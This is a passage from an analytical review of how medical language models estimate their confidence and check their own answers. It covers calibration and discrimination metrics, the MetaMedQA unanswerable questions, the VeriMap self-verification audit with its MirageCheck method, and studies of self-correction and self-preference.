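The method works best when a single token expresses the whole decision. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the later version of *Different Questions, Different Models*, Testoni and Calixto had models write long answers to clinical questions and averaged the probabilities of all the tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model that reasons before it answers, this average had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy over ten samples. Most tokens in a long answer reflect wording or grammar, so their probabilities are only weakly related to the diagnosis.

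A related problem arises with reasoning models, which have usually settled on an option before they write the letter of their final answer. The model may then assign that letter a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning was unsound. Bentegeac and colleagues expect this to make uncertainty harder to estimate, but they did not test any reasoning models.

Testoni and Calixto tried to estimate confidence from the reasoning text instead. They measured its length, counted its self-directed questions and uses of "Wait", then fitted a formula to 40% of the questions using the known answers. On the remaining questions from common specialties, the formula had an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for another reasoning model. The method needs only one run per question, but long and hesitant reasoning may mainly indicate that the question is hard.

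#### Difficulty or error

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that confidence can reflect more than difficulty. The researchers built cases of memory problems that pointed to either Alzheimer-type disease or depression, and varied how strongly the evidence favoured one cause. The model's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell when information was missing. It was also higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for evidence strength and prompt format.

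This test is more demanding than those in most exam studies, though artificial cases with two possible diagnoses are far simpler than a real consultation. In an exploratory comparison, newer GPT models were not always better than older ones at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones, so developers would have to measure this ability again for each release.

### Why an ECE of 0.10 does not mean one confident error in ten

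Boie and colleagues tested newer models but measured calibration instead of discrimination. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of exam questions, and gave all 2,000 to six models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
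| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The paper states that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations "at a rate of at least one in ten decisions". This doesn't follow, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy and doesn't count errors. Four invented models, each answering 100 questions with the same confidence throughout, show how far the two can differ:

| Stated confidence on every answer | Right answers | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of 90% or more |
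|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 0 | 10 |

The claim holds for the first model. The second is often wrong but never confidently, and the third makes no errors. The fourth is confidently wrong on one question in ten and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

There is a weaker version of the claim that is true. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. This can be rewritten as

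$$\text{error rate}=\text{ECE}+(1-\text{average confidence})$$

An ECE of 0.10 would then mean that at least 10% of the answers were wrong, but it wouldn't show how confident the model was in those answers. In Boie and colleagues' own results, Gemini 2.5 had an ECE of 0.094 and was wrong on only 9.6% of questions, so it can't have been confidently wrong on 10% of them.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* counts confident errors by six models from late 2026 that return a probability for each option. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.784 for Kev 4B to 0.901 for Jev, with GPT-6 Luna at 0.895. Mercury Decide and Clef both had an AUROC of 0.865, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, Mercury Decide got 7.4% wrong and Clef got 3.4% wrong. A clinic that accepted answers at or above that threshold would see about twice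 the error rate with Mercury Decide as with Clef, although setting a separate cut-off for each model could reduce the difference.

Kev 4B had the lowest AUROC, yet only 3.0% of its answers with confidence of 0.90 or higher were wrong. It gave confidence that high on just 199 of 1,273 questions, compared with 1,042 for Mercury Decide. Studies therefore need to report the number of high-confidence answers alongside their error rate.

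#### Variation by specialty

Boie and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. They conclude that a clinician may face more confident errors in preventive medicine than in dermatology, and recommend that developers report calibration separately for each specialty.

The threefold difference probably reflects the models' accuracy more than how well they judge themselves. If a model states about 95% confidence on every question, its ECE is the gap between 95% and its accuracy, so it will look worse calibrated wherever it makes more errors. The models were most accurate on skin questions, which had the lowest ECE, and least accurate on social and preventive medicine, which had the highest. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty or style of the questions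 could have influenced the result.

Small samples also inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% on every question will be right 90% of the time in the long run, but over 100 questions its accuracy will typically miss 90% by 2 or 3 points, and a miss in either direction adds to ECE. Splitting the answers evenly among four bins would raise the typical gap to about 5 points. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE on 100 questions at a time and averaged the results, so part of the best scores, 0.041 for skin and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is probably noise.

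Testoni and Calixto also measured discrimination by specialty, meaning how well a model's semantic entropy separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The best-calibrated model often didn't have the best discrimination. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly and its calibration was among the worst, but it had the highest AUROC, the measure of discrimination, in that specialty. OpenBioLLM-70B, which was trained on medical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

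Medical training can also improve calibration without helping a model find its errors. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 27B with MedGemma 27B, its medical counterpart, on eight years of Spain's residency exam. MedGemma was 2.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma, but it was also less confident, which lowered its ECE by 0.026. Their AUROCs differed by only 0.002. All four models in the study were overconfident, with average confidence of 91% to 99% and accuracy of 62% to 76%.

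### Combining stated confidence with agreement

If a model gives the same answer in all 20 runs on many questions, agreement can't rank those questions, but stated confidence might. Han and colleagues tested this idea on their 94 ultrasound cases. They asked for a confidence percentage in each of the 20 runs and gave every option a weighted score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{n_a}{n}\times\bar{c}_a$$

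Here $n_a$ is the number of runs that chose option $a$, $n$ is the total number of runs, and $\bar{c}_a$ is the average confidence in the runs that chose it. If 12 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80% and 8 choose B with 90%, A scores 48 and B scores 36. The highest score, here 48, becomes the model's confidence in the case. The table gives AUROCs for this score and its components.

| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Stated confidence, average | Agreement over 20 runs | Combined score |
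|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The combined score's AUROC was at most 0.052 higher than that of agreement alone. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% interval for the combined score's AUROC was 0.731 to 0.920, which overlaps heavily with the interval for agreement alone. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, so they call for a test on new cases.

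For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the confidence stated in the first run did better than the combined score. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first applies to the first answer and the combined score applies to the option that ranked first after 20 runs. Han and colleagues think chance may explain why the first-run confidence did well for Claude and GPT-5 and badly for Gemini. If the result does hold up, using a single run would save a lot of time. GPT-5 took about 70 seconds per case for one run and almost half an hour for 20.

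Calibration improved more clearly. GPT-5's ECE fell from 0.176 with the first stated confidence to 0.098 with the combined score. Much of this drop may come from the formula itself, which multiplies two numbers that can't exceed 100%. The result can never be higher than either number, and lowering an overconfident model's scores usually brings them closer to its accuracy.

### Questions with no right option or no answer

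In most of these exam studies, the right answer is among the options. MetaMedQA, a test that Griot and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions where it isn't, and others that nobody could answer. Warner and colleagues explain that each of its 1,373 questions has two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer". *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that a medical option is correct for 1,096 questions, "None of the above" is correct for 115, and the remaining 162 are unanswerable, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist.

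In the 2026 reanalysis *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, GPT-5.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.819, much higher than that of older models. Its average confidence was 91.2%, its accuracy was 84.9% and its ECE was 0.062. However, it recognised only 67.8% of the missing answers and 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was still high when it was wrong. *Jev in Medicine* adds results for two models from late 2026.

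| Model | Missing answers recognised | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Jev | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 73.9% | 8.6% |

The AUROC for GPT-5.5 may overstate how well it can tell when its answers are wrong. The percentages imply that it got 37 of the 115 questions with missing answers wrong, along with 71 of the 162 unanswerable questions. Those 108 errors are about half of its total of 207, though the two groups make up only a fifth of the test. GPT-5.5 could therefore raise its AUROC just by stating lower confidence on odd-looking questions, even if it could not tell which of its answers to ordinary questions were wrong.

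#### Why these are not the same as detecting an error

A model that picks "None of the above" when the right option is missing has answered correctly, so it has no error to detect. The result doesn't show whether the model would notice its error on an ordinary question where it has chosen pneumonia and the right answer, pulmonary embolism, is also listed. Catching that error requires comparing two plausible diagnoses, whereas noticing a missing answer requires judging that every listed diagnosis is poor.

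Probabilities calculated only over the listed options can hide the second kind of problem. Suppose a model answering freely would give 4% to gout, 0.2% to another listed diagnosis, 0.1% to each of the other two, and almost all the rest to lupus, which isn't listed. Scaling the four listed probabilities to add up to 100% raises gout to 0.04 ÷ 0.044, or about 91%. Madrid-García and colleagues warn that their rheumatology test works this way, so a forced answer can get a high probability because it is the least implausible option.

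The researchers then added "None of the above" as an option in every case. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases where the right diagnosis was missing and in none of the 52 where it was listed. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of the 18 and in 32 of the 52. Laya recognised more missing answers, but it chose the option at an even higher rate when the right diagnosis was listed (62% versus 50%). Recognition rates, like catch rates, therefore need to be reported with a false alarm rate.

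Recognising that a question is unanswerable also differs from detecting an error in the model's own answer. A model might identify an organ as fictional and still be unable to tell which of its diagnoses of real conditions are wrong. It might also choose an answer about the fictional organ but state only 30% confidence. MetaMedQA would score that as a failure to recognise that the question was unanswerable, but a confidence threshold above 30% would flag the answer.

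Scores also depend heavily on whether the prompt warns the model that some questions are unanswerable. GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of these questions with a standard prompt and 44% to 52% with prompts that included a warning, according to *Jev in Medicine*. The warnings added no medical knowledge, so the low score mostly reflected a tendency to avoid calling questions unanswerable. GPT-6 Sol and Jev received no warning. GPT-5.5 had to state for every question whether it needed more information. This may have worked as a hint, which could explain why it did so much better than the newer GPT-6 Sol.

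The scoring can also understate how often a model detects a flawed question. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, Jev chose "I don't know" 10 times and "None of the above" 38 times. MetaMedQA marks those 38 answers as wrong, although it is reasonable to reject every listed fact about an organ that doesn't exist.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) separates the two situations more cleanly. One version of a question leaves out the right answer, and another leaves out the clinical details needed to reach it. Each version has its own extra option, which the prompt explains, so a low score is less likely to reflect reluctance to use that option. However, a clinician who leaves out a crucial test result won't usually warn the model that something is missing.

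## Studies that have the model judge or revise its own answer

Researchers can also show a model its finished answer and ask whether the answer is correct, or let the model revise it. So far, neither method has made medical models reliable at judging their own answers. Small vision-language models accept most of their wrong answers about images as correct. When two older GPT models reviewed their own exam answers, their scores rose or fell by at most two percentage points.

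### Verdicts on medical images

Jin and colleagues designed VeriMap, an audit of how well a vision-language model checks its own answers. They tested six small open-weight models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain questions about scans, PathVQA about tissue slides, and PMC-VQA about figures from research papers, while MedXpert-QA contains expert-level questions. Each model judged its own unchanged answers as described earlier, replying "correct" or "incorrect" with a short justification.

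Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the verifiers accepted an average of 71.0% of wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 55%, which implies that they accepted roughly 81% of right answers, only about 10 percentage points more.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Own-error odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 58.8% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 56.9% | 3.17 |
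| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 56.7% | 2.32 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 77% | 52.9% | 8.53 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87% | 53.2% | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 52.7% | 4.36 |

The models varied widely in the share of answers they accepted, but none was good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Phi-4 rejected more than half of its wrong answers but, judging from the same figures, also rejected about 36% of its right ones. The medically trained models, Lingshu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision, showed no clear advantage over the three general models. Jin and colleagues also sorted the questions into seven types, such as naming the kind of scan, locating a structure and choosing between diagnoses, and found that the models weren't consistently reliable on any of them.

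In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The datasets differ in many ways besides their subject, so this doesn't prove that medicine itself causes the problem. Still, a verifier's good result on everyday photographs doesn't reliably predict its performance on medical images.

### Why verifiers accept their own errors more often

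The last column of the table comes from the test mentioned earlier, in which all six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers, giving 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. Jin and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for how lenient each verifier was, how convincing each model's errors were, and which dataset the question came from. It also allows for some questions and answers being easier to accept than others.

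The own-error odds ratio is a verifier's odds of accepting its own errors divided by its odds of accepting comparable errors by other models, where odds are the number of acceptances per rejection. If a verifier accepts 60% of the other models' errors, its odds are 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the odds to 3.48 for its own errors, so it would accept 78% of them. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise that share to 93%.

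All six ratios are well above 1, but the cause is unclear. A verifier's own errors all come from questions it got wrong. The other models' errors include many on questions it got right, and it can reject those easily because they conflict with its own correct answer. Part of each ratio may therefore reflect gaps in the verifier's knowledge, regardless of who wrote the answer. The statistical model includes a term for each verifier's leniency on each question, but it treats that leniency as unrelated to whether the verifier got the question wrong, so it probably can't remove the whole effect.

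In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on tasks outside medicine. They repeated four earlier studies in which a model chose between its own answer and another model's. When the judge's own answer was worse, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from a different model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, authorship couldn't be the reason. On average, the explanation accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The share could differ for accept-or-reject verdicts on medical images, but some of VeriMap's own-error effect probably has the same cause.

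Some models may also favour their own answers whether they are right or wrong. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, but the gap varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma 4, 14 for Lingshu and 10 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. For the other three models it was close to zero or reversed, with wide margins of error. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio in the table, but it favoured its right and wrong answers about equally, so its ratio may reflect a general preference for its own answers.

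The check is lenient in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Rewording the answer before the check might help if the model rates answers in its own style more highly, but a model that can't work out the answer needs more information.

### Relying more on the image, or hiding the answer

Earlier research suggested that false acceptance may also occur because the verifier makes too little use of the image or because the proposed answer biases it. Jin and colleagues tested both explanations, but neither led to a reliable remedy.

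To test whether the verifiers used the image, the researchers replaced each picture with the most similar other picture from the same dataset and question type. After the swap, the verifiers still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 79.6% of the correct ones. (The paper's main text gives 66.4% and 70.4%, a similar gap.) If the verifiers had accepted wrong answers because they ignored the image, they should have kept accepting those much more often than the correct answers. Swapping the image therefore changed some verdicts without selectively removing the false acceptances. The high rates don't prove that the verifiers ignored the images, because the most similar picture may have shown the same finding.

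In a more direct test on 194 cases from SLAKE, the researchers showed the verifier where to look by either marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it. Marking reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4 points. Cropping reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8 points. The sample was small, and neither method produced a statistically significant change in how well the verifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Two published methods that strengthen a model's use of the image, CausalLens and ClearSight, also left average balanced accuracy at about 55%.

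Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its proposed answer seldom corrected an error. Most new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and only 125 of 1,503 regraded attempts (8.3%) produced the right answer. Used alone as a check that accepts an answer if the new attempt matches it, re-solving passed about 90% of wrong answers. It was slightly more useful as a second check on answers the verifier had already accepted, raising balanced accuracy on PMC-VQA from 56.4% to 58.2%.

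In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues took 40 images with a marked structure and asked, for example, whether its centre was in the left or right half of the picture. One version of the prompt included the structure's horizontal position, which answers that question. Another included its vertical position, which is true but irrelevant. The five verifiers gave the correct verdict in 57% of attempts with the relevant fact, 44% with the irrelevant one and 48% with neither.

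Giving the verifiers the relevant fact clearly helped, but they still failed in more than 40% of attempts. Some attempts produced no readable verdict, and only 60% of the readable verdicts were correct. These small models often failed to draw a simple conclusion from a coordinate in the prompt, so better image perception would solve only part of the problem.

### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues then built MirageCheck around the narrower check described earlier, which uses a disagreement between two answers to choose what to look for in the image. The same model carries out every step in a fresh context, and the method rechecks only answers that the verifier has already accepted.

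Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the patient's right lung, and the model is asked which side the fluid is on. It answers "left", which would be an easy mistake to make because X-rays normally show the patient's right side on the left of the picture. When asked to check that answer, the model accepts it.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says "right". A text-only step receives both answers but no image. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "At which edge of the picture is the lower corner of the lung blunted?" Fluid often hides the sharp corner between the lung and the diaphragm.
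2. **Measure.** The model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It reports that the blunted corner is at the left edge of the picture, and the system saves this observation.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the observation and both answers in random order, without being told which one came first. The left edge of the picture is the patient's right side, so the observation supports "right". The system therefore withdraws its acceptance of "left".

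The method uses the second answer only to decide what to measure, not as evidence against the first. It can fail at any step. If the model answers "left" both times, there is no disagreement to test. The model could also misread the image in the Measure step or confuse the two sides again in the Bind step.

To test whether hiding the answers mattered, Jin and colleagues let the model see both answers during the Measure step. False acceptance rose by about 3 points on PathVQA. Removing any of the three steps reduced balanced accuracy on a PathVQA subset from 58.3% to between 45.4% and 54.6%.

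### What 61% balanced accuracy is worth

The strongest competing method was Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), in which the model writes down what it sees before it receives the proposed answer. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy, plain check | Balanced accuracy, SGV | Balanced accuracy, MirageCheck | Wrong answers accepted, SGV | Wrong answers accepted, MirageCheck |
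|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 53.5% | 56.1% | 62.1% | 58.1% | 32.4% |
| VQA-RAD | 55.4% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| SLAKE | 59.7% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 61.6% | 44.8% |
| MedXpert-QA | 52.0% | 52.5% | 51.8% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| PMC-VQA | 57.0% | 60.9% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 36.0% |
| Average | 55.5% | 57.8% | 61.2% | 58.9% | 39.5% |

Another table in the paper gives averages by model, which should match the averages above because they cover the same 30 combinations. In this table, balanced accuracy is 59.9% for MirageCheck and 57.3% for SGV, and the reduction in false acceptance is 15 points instead of 19. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but MirageCheck does better than SGV in both tables.

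On MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers than SGV but rejected more right ones. Its balanced accuracy of 51.8% implies that it rejected about 54% of the right answers, compared with 39% for SGV. Every method was close to chance on this dataset. The questions are very hard for small models, and a model can't use an observation to decide an answer if it doesn't understand what the observation means.

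An average balanced accuracy of 61% is an improvement but still poor. Because each verdict is either accept or reject, the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, 0.61. This is near the lower end of the 0.56 to 0.79 found in medical studies of repeated questioning, although the models and tasks differ.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 image questions and gets 410 right, which is close to these models' average accuracy in one of the tests. The plain check would accept about 334 right answers and 419 wrong ones, so 44% of the accepted answers would be right. MirageCheck would accept about 254 right answers and 233 wrong ones, raising that share to only 52%.

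If the model were more accurate, its approved answers would be less likely to be wrong, but the check would raise many more false alarms. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were right and the check worked equally well, it would catch 60 of the 100 errors. It would also reject 342 right answers, so about 85% of its rejections would be mistaken.

MirageCheck also needs about nine calls to the model per question. Jin and colleagues tested whether extra calls alone could explain the improvement by taking a majority vote over nine plain verdicts. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck on the same cases. This comparison is fairly weak, because the temperature was zero and the nine verdicts would usually have been the same. Their random-rejection control is also flawed, because by the paper's own figures it overturned far fewer acceptances than MirageCheck did. But overturning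 more at random would only have moved balanced accuracy closer to 50%, so better discrimination remains the best explanation for the result.

### Feeding the verdict into the next answer

Some systems use the model's verdict as feedback and have it try again. Jin and colleagues tested this in a five-turn loop. At each turn, a fresh verifier judged the current answer, and its verdict and explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt.

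Repeating the process rarely corrected an error. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models also changed right answers into wrong ones. The wording of the feedback prompt may have contributed, since the models were told to give "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was.

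With MirageCheck as the verifier, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began, so the method prevented the decline but did not improve accuracy overall. About half of its advantage over the plain loop came from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which ended at 59.5% accuracy on VQA-RAD with MirageCheck and 34.0% with the plain check.

Over the loop's five turns, MirageCheck reduced the share of errors that were falsely approved at least once from 87.7% to 42.7%. With MedGemma, however, false approvals increased on three of the five datasets. A developer would therefore have to test the method on their particular model before relying on it.

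### Revising answers to medical exam questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested revision on text in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, reasoned step by step and chose an answer. A second prompt then told the model to act as a critical reviewer of medical reasoning and look for factual errors or flaws in logic. The model either accepted its answer or wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds. Unlike the verifiers in VeriMap, it could see its original reasoning, which may have made a wrong answer look more convincing.

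The questions came from US licensing exams (MedQA), Spanish specialty exams (HeadQA) and research abstracts (PubMedQA).

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | +5 or about +13 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | +6 or about +15 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
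| PubMedQA | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

The MedQA changes are uncertain because Zhan and colleagues report a test size of 1,273 questions, but their percentages fit 500 questions exactly. They may have used a subset. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, and further rounds didn't reliably improve it. Eryılmaz and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from a set of prompting techniques that included checking the answer in several passes.

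A net loss of nine right answers could mean that the model corrected none of its errors and spoiled nine right answers, or that it corrected 30 errors and spoiled 39 right answers. Zhan and colleagues set out to study whether reflection corrects errors, keeps them or introduces new ones, but they don't report how often each happened.

Their other figures do set limits for GPT-4o on PubMedQA. It began with 354 right answers and 146 wrong ones. It was satisfied with more than 85% of its 500 answers at the first review, so it can have changed at most 74. If it corrected $c$ errors, it must have spoiled $c+9$ right answers to end with a net loss of nine. Together these changes can't exceed 74:

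$$c+(c+9)\le 74$$

GPT-4o corrected at most 32 of its 146 errors, leaving at least 114 (78%) wrong, and changed between 9 and 41 right answers to wrong ones. Without the exact counts, it is unclear whether the net loss of nine right answers was due to chance. Nine new errors and no corrections would be unlikely to happen by chance, but 41 new errors and 32 corrections could easily be random variation.

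Zhan and colleagues suggest that scores improved on MedQA because its questions need several steps of reasoning, so a review may reveal something the model overlooked. PubMedQA errors may come from misreading the evidence in the abstract, and a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it again. The explanation is plausible, but the gains on MedQA are too small to test it.

#### Retrying only the answers known to be wrong

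In some studies, the model revises only answers that people have already identified as bad. In *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, four models answered 59 urology questions, and the researchers prompted them again on responses rated below 10 out of 30 points. Scores rose by an average of 6.2 points for o3-mini high (an OpenAI reasoning model set to reason for longer) and 2.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.

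The study tested only whether the models could correct errors, because the raters had already found them. It also didn't show how many good answers the models would have made worse if asked to reconsider those too. Very low scores also tend to rise on a second attempt, because some of them are partly due to bad luck. Only six of o3-mini high's 59 answers scored below 10, so its average gain is based on very few cases.

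#### Revising when new evidence arrives

Models revise their answers much more successfully when they learn something new about the patient. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,035 cases to models one piece at a time. The models saw the diagnostic question at the start and could answer, wait or change their answer at any point. Changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong.

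On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% on its first answers to 94.8% on its final answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 87.7% to 93.2%. When the same models saw the whole case at once, they scored 95.5% and 94.1%, respectively. Revision therefore raised their accuracy only to roughly what it would have been if they had waited, so the errors they corrected came largely from answering too early. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could find the errors that remained after they had seen the whole case.

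Small models benefited much less. MedGemma 1.5 4B, one of the models in VeriMap, went from 31.8% to 32.4% as the evidence arrived, even though it scored 67.9% when given the whole case at once. Its weak results in the five-turn loop may partly reflect a general difficulty revising an answer over several turns.

### Larger and newer models

VeriMap's models are much smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026, which may answer and check medical questions very differently. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-5 consistently outperformed GPT-4o on tests including VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA. But a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at finding its own errors.

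*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives results for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, on 7,227 trivia questions. When shown its own answers, the model accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is close to VeriMap's average, but Gemma rejected very few right answers, so about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. A rejection would therefore be a useful warning, even though the model missed most of its errors.

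Letting Gemma answer again raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The temperature was zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the gain. Gemma was also better at rejecting wrong answers it hadn't written than at rejecting its own, especially when the answers it hadn't written were implausible. A test with planted errors would therefore have overstated how well it judges its own work.

#### Fewer errors, but more convincing ones

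In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. More accurate models tended to be better verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. This could happen if stronger models stop making easily spotted errors, leaving the ones that are hardest for them to detect.

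Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as verifier gain, which is the percentage of accepted answers that are right minus the percentage of all answers that are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 image questions, the gain is about 3 points for the plain check and 11 for MirageCheck. Self-checking gave smaller gains than checking by a different model, and recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Lu and colleagues suggest that the recent models already check their work while answering, so another check adds little.

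Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found a similar pattern when models chose between two answers. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the best judges overall. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 73% of the time on a general-knowledge exam and 86% on mathematics problems. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports the same weakness in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. When DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers against those of other models, it beat them 73% of the time, while the true figure was 66%.

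Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a model that can't solve a question may choose the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues also found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem. This is encouraging for current reasoning models, since the verifiers in VeriMap gave their verdict before a brief justification.

#### Unused ability to find errors

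Some evidence suggests that models can recognise more of their errors than they normally report. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error in someone else's. The average "blind spot", meaning errors that models corrected only when they came from someone else, was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, it was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced the average blind spot of the 14 open models by 89.3%.

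That fix may not work for clinical errors. Much of the benchmark is mathematical reasoning, where a model can often find a faulty step by redoing it. In the MedQA experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model told to critically re-examine its unanimous answers changed none of them. VeriMap also presented each answer in a fresh context without naming its author, and the verifiers still accepted most of the wrong ones.

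Better prompts and training can help models find errors that are easy to check. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors in proofs about 13 percentage points more often than the strongest models. But 12 specialised prompts together let one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find all but 3 of 140 errors. The researchers searched for prompts that worked on those same errors, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do with the right guidance than of how well it would do on new proofs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their solutions made their checks much more accurate.

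Medical facts also change, which makes self-checking harder. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real-world data, which gives some reason to expect self-checking to work. But after the open models were trained on a changed answer, they gave the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct. A verifier with the same problem could approve a drug dose that a newer guideline had replaced, even if it would give the current dose when asked directly.

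VeriMap's 71% false acceptance rate and its odds ratios are therefore poor estimates for a large current model. Stronger models probably make fewer errors in their first answers and reject fewer right ones. But tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek-V3, show no sign that models stop approving their own errors as they improve. Most of that evidence comes from outside medicine, so a hospital would need to measure how often its own model approves wrong answers and rejects right ones before treating the model's approval as a safety check.

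## Whether models that agree with themselves make fewer clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models on clinical advice and found that those that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. A hospital choosing between two models with similar exam scores might prefer the one that agrees with itself more often, because its checks should be more in line with its answers, but this finding is a good reason not to choose on that basis. It doesn't show that self-agreement causes mistakes.

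### Twelve tests of self-agreement

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's output with its own later verdict. They tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, which made four of the ten, partly funded the work. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional tasks. The model first named the concept a question depended on, such as "myocardial infarction", and then took one of twelve tests involving that concept. They ran 3,951 trials on 491 concepts.

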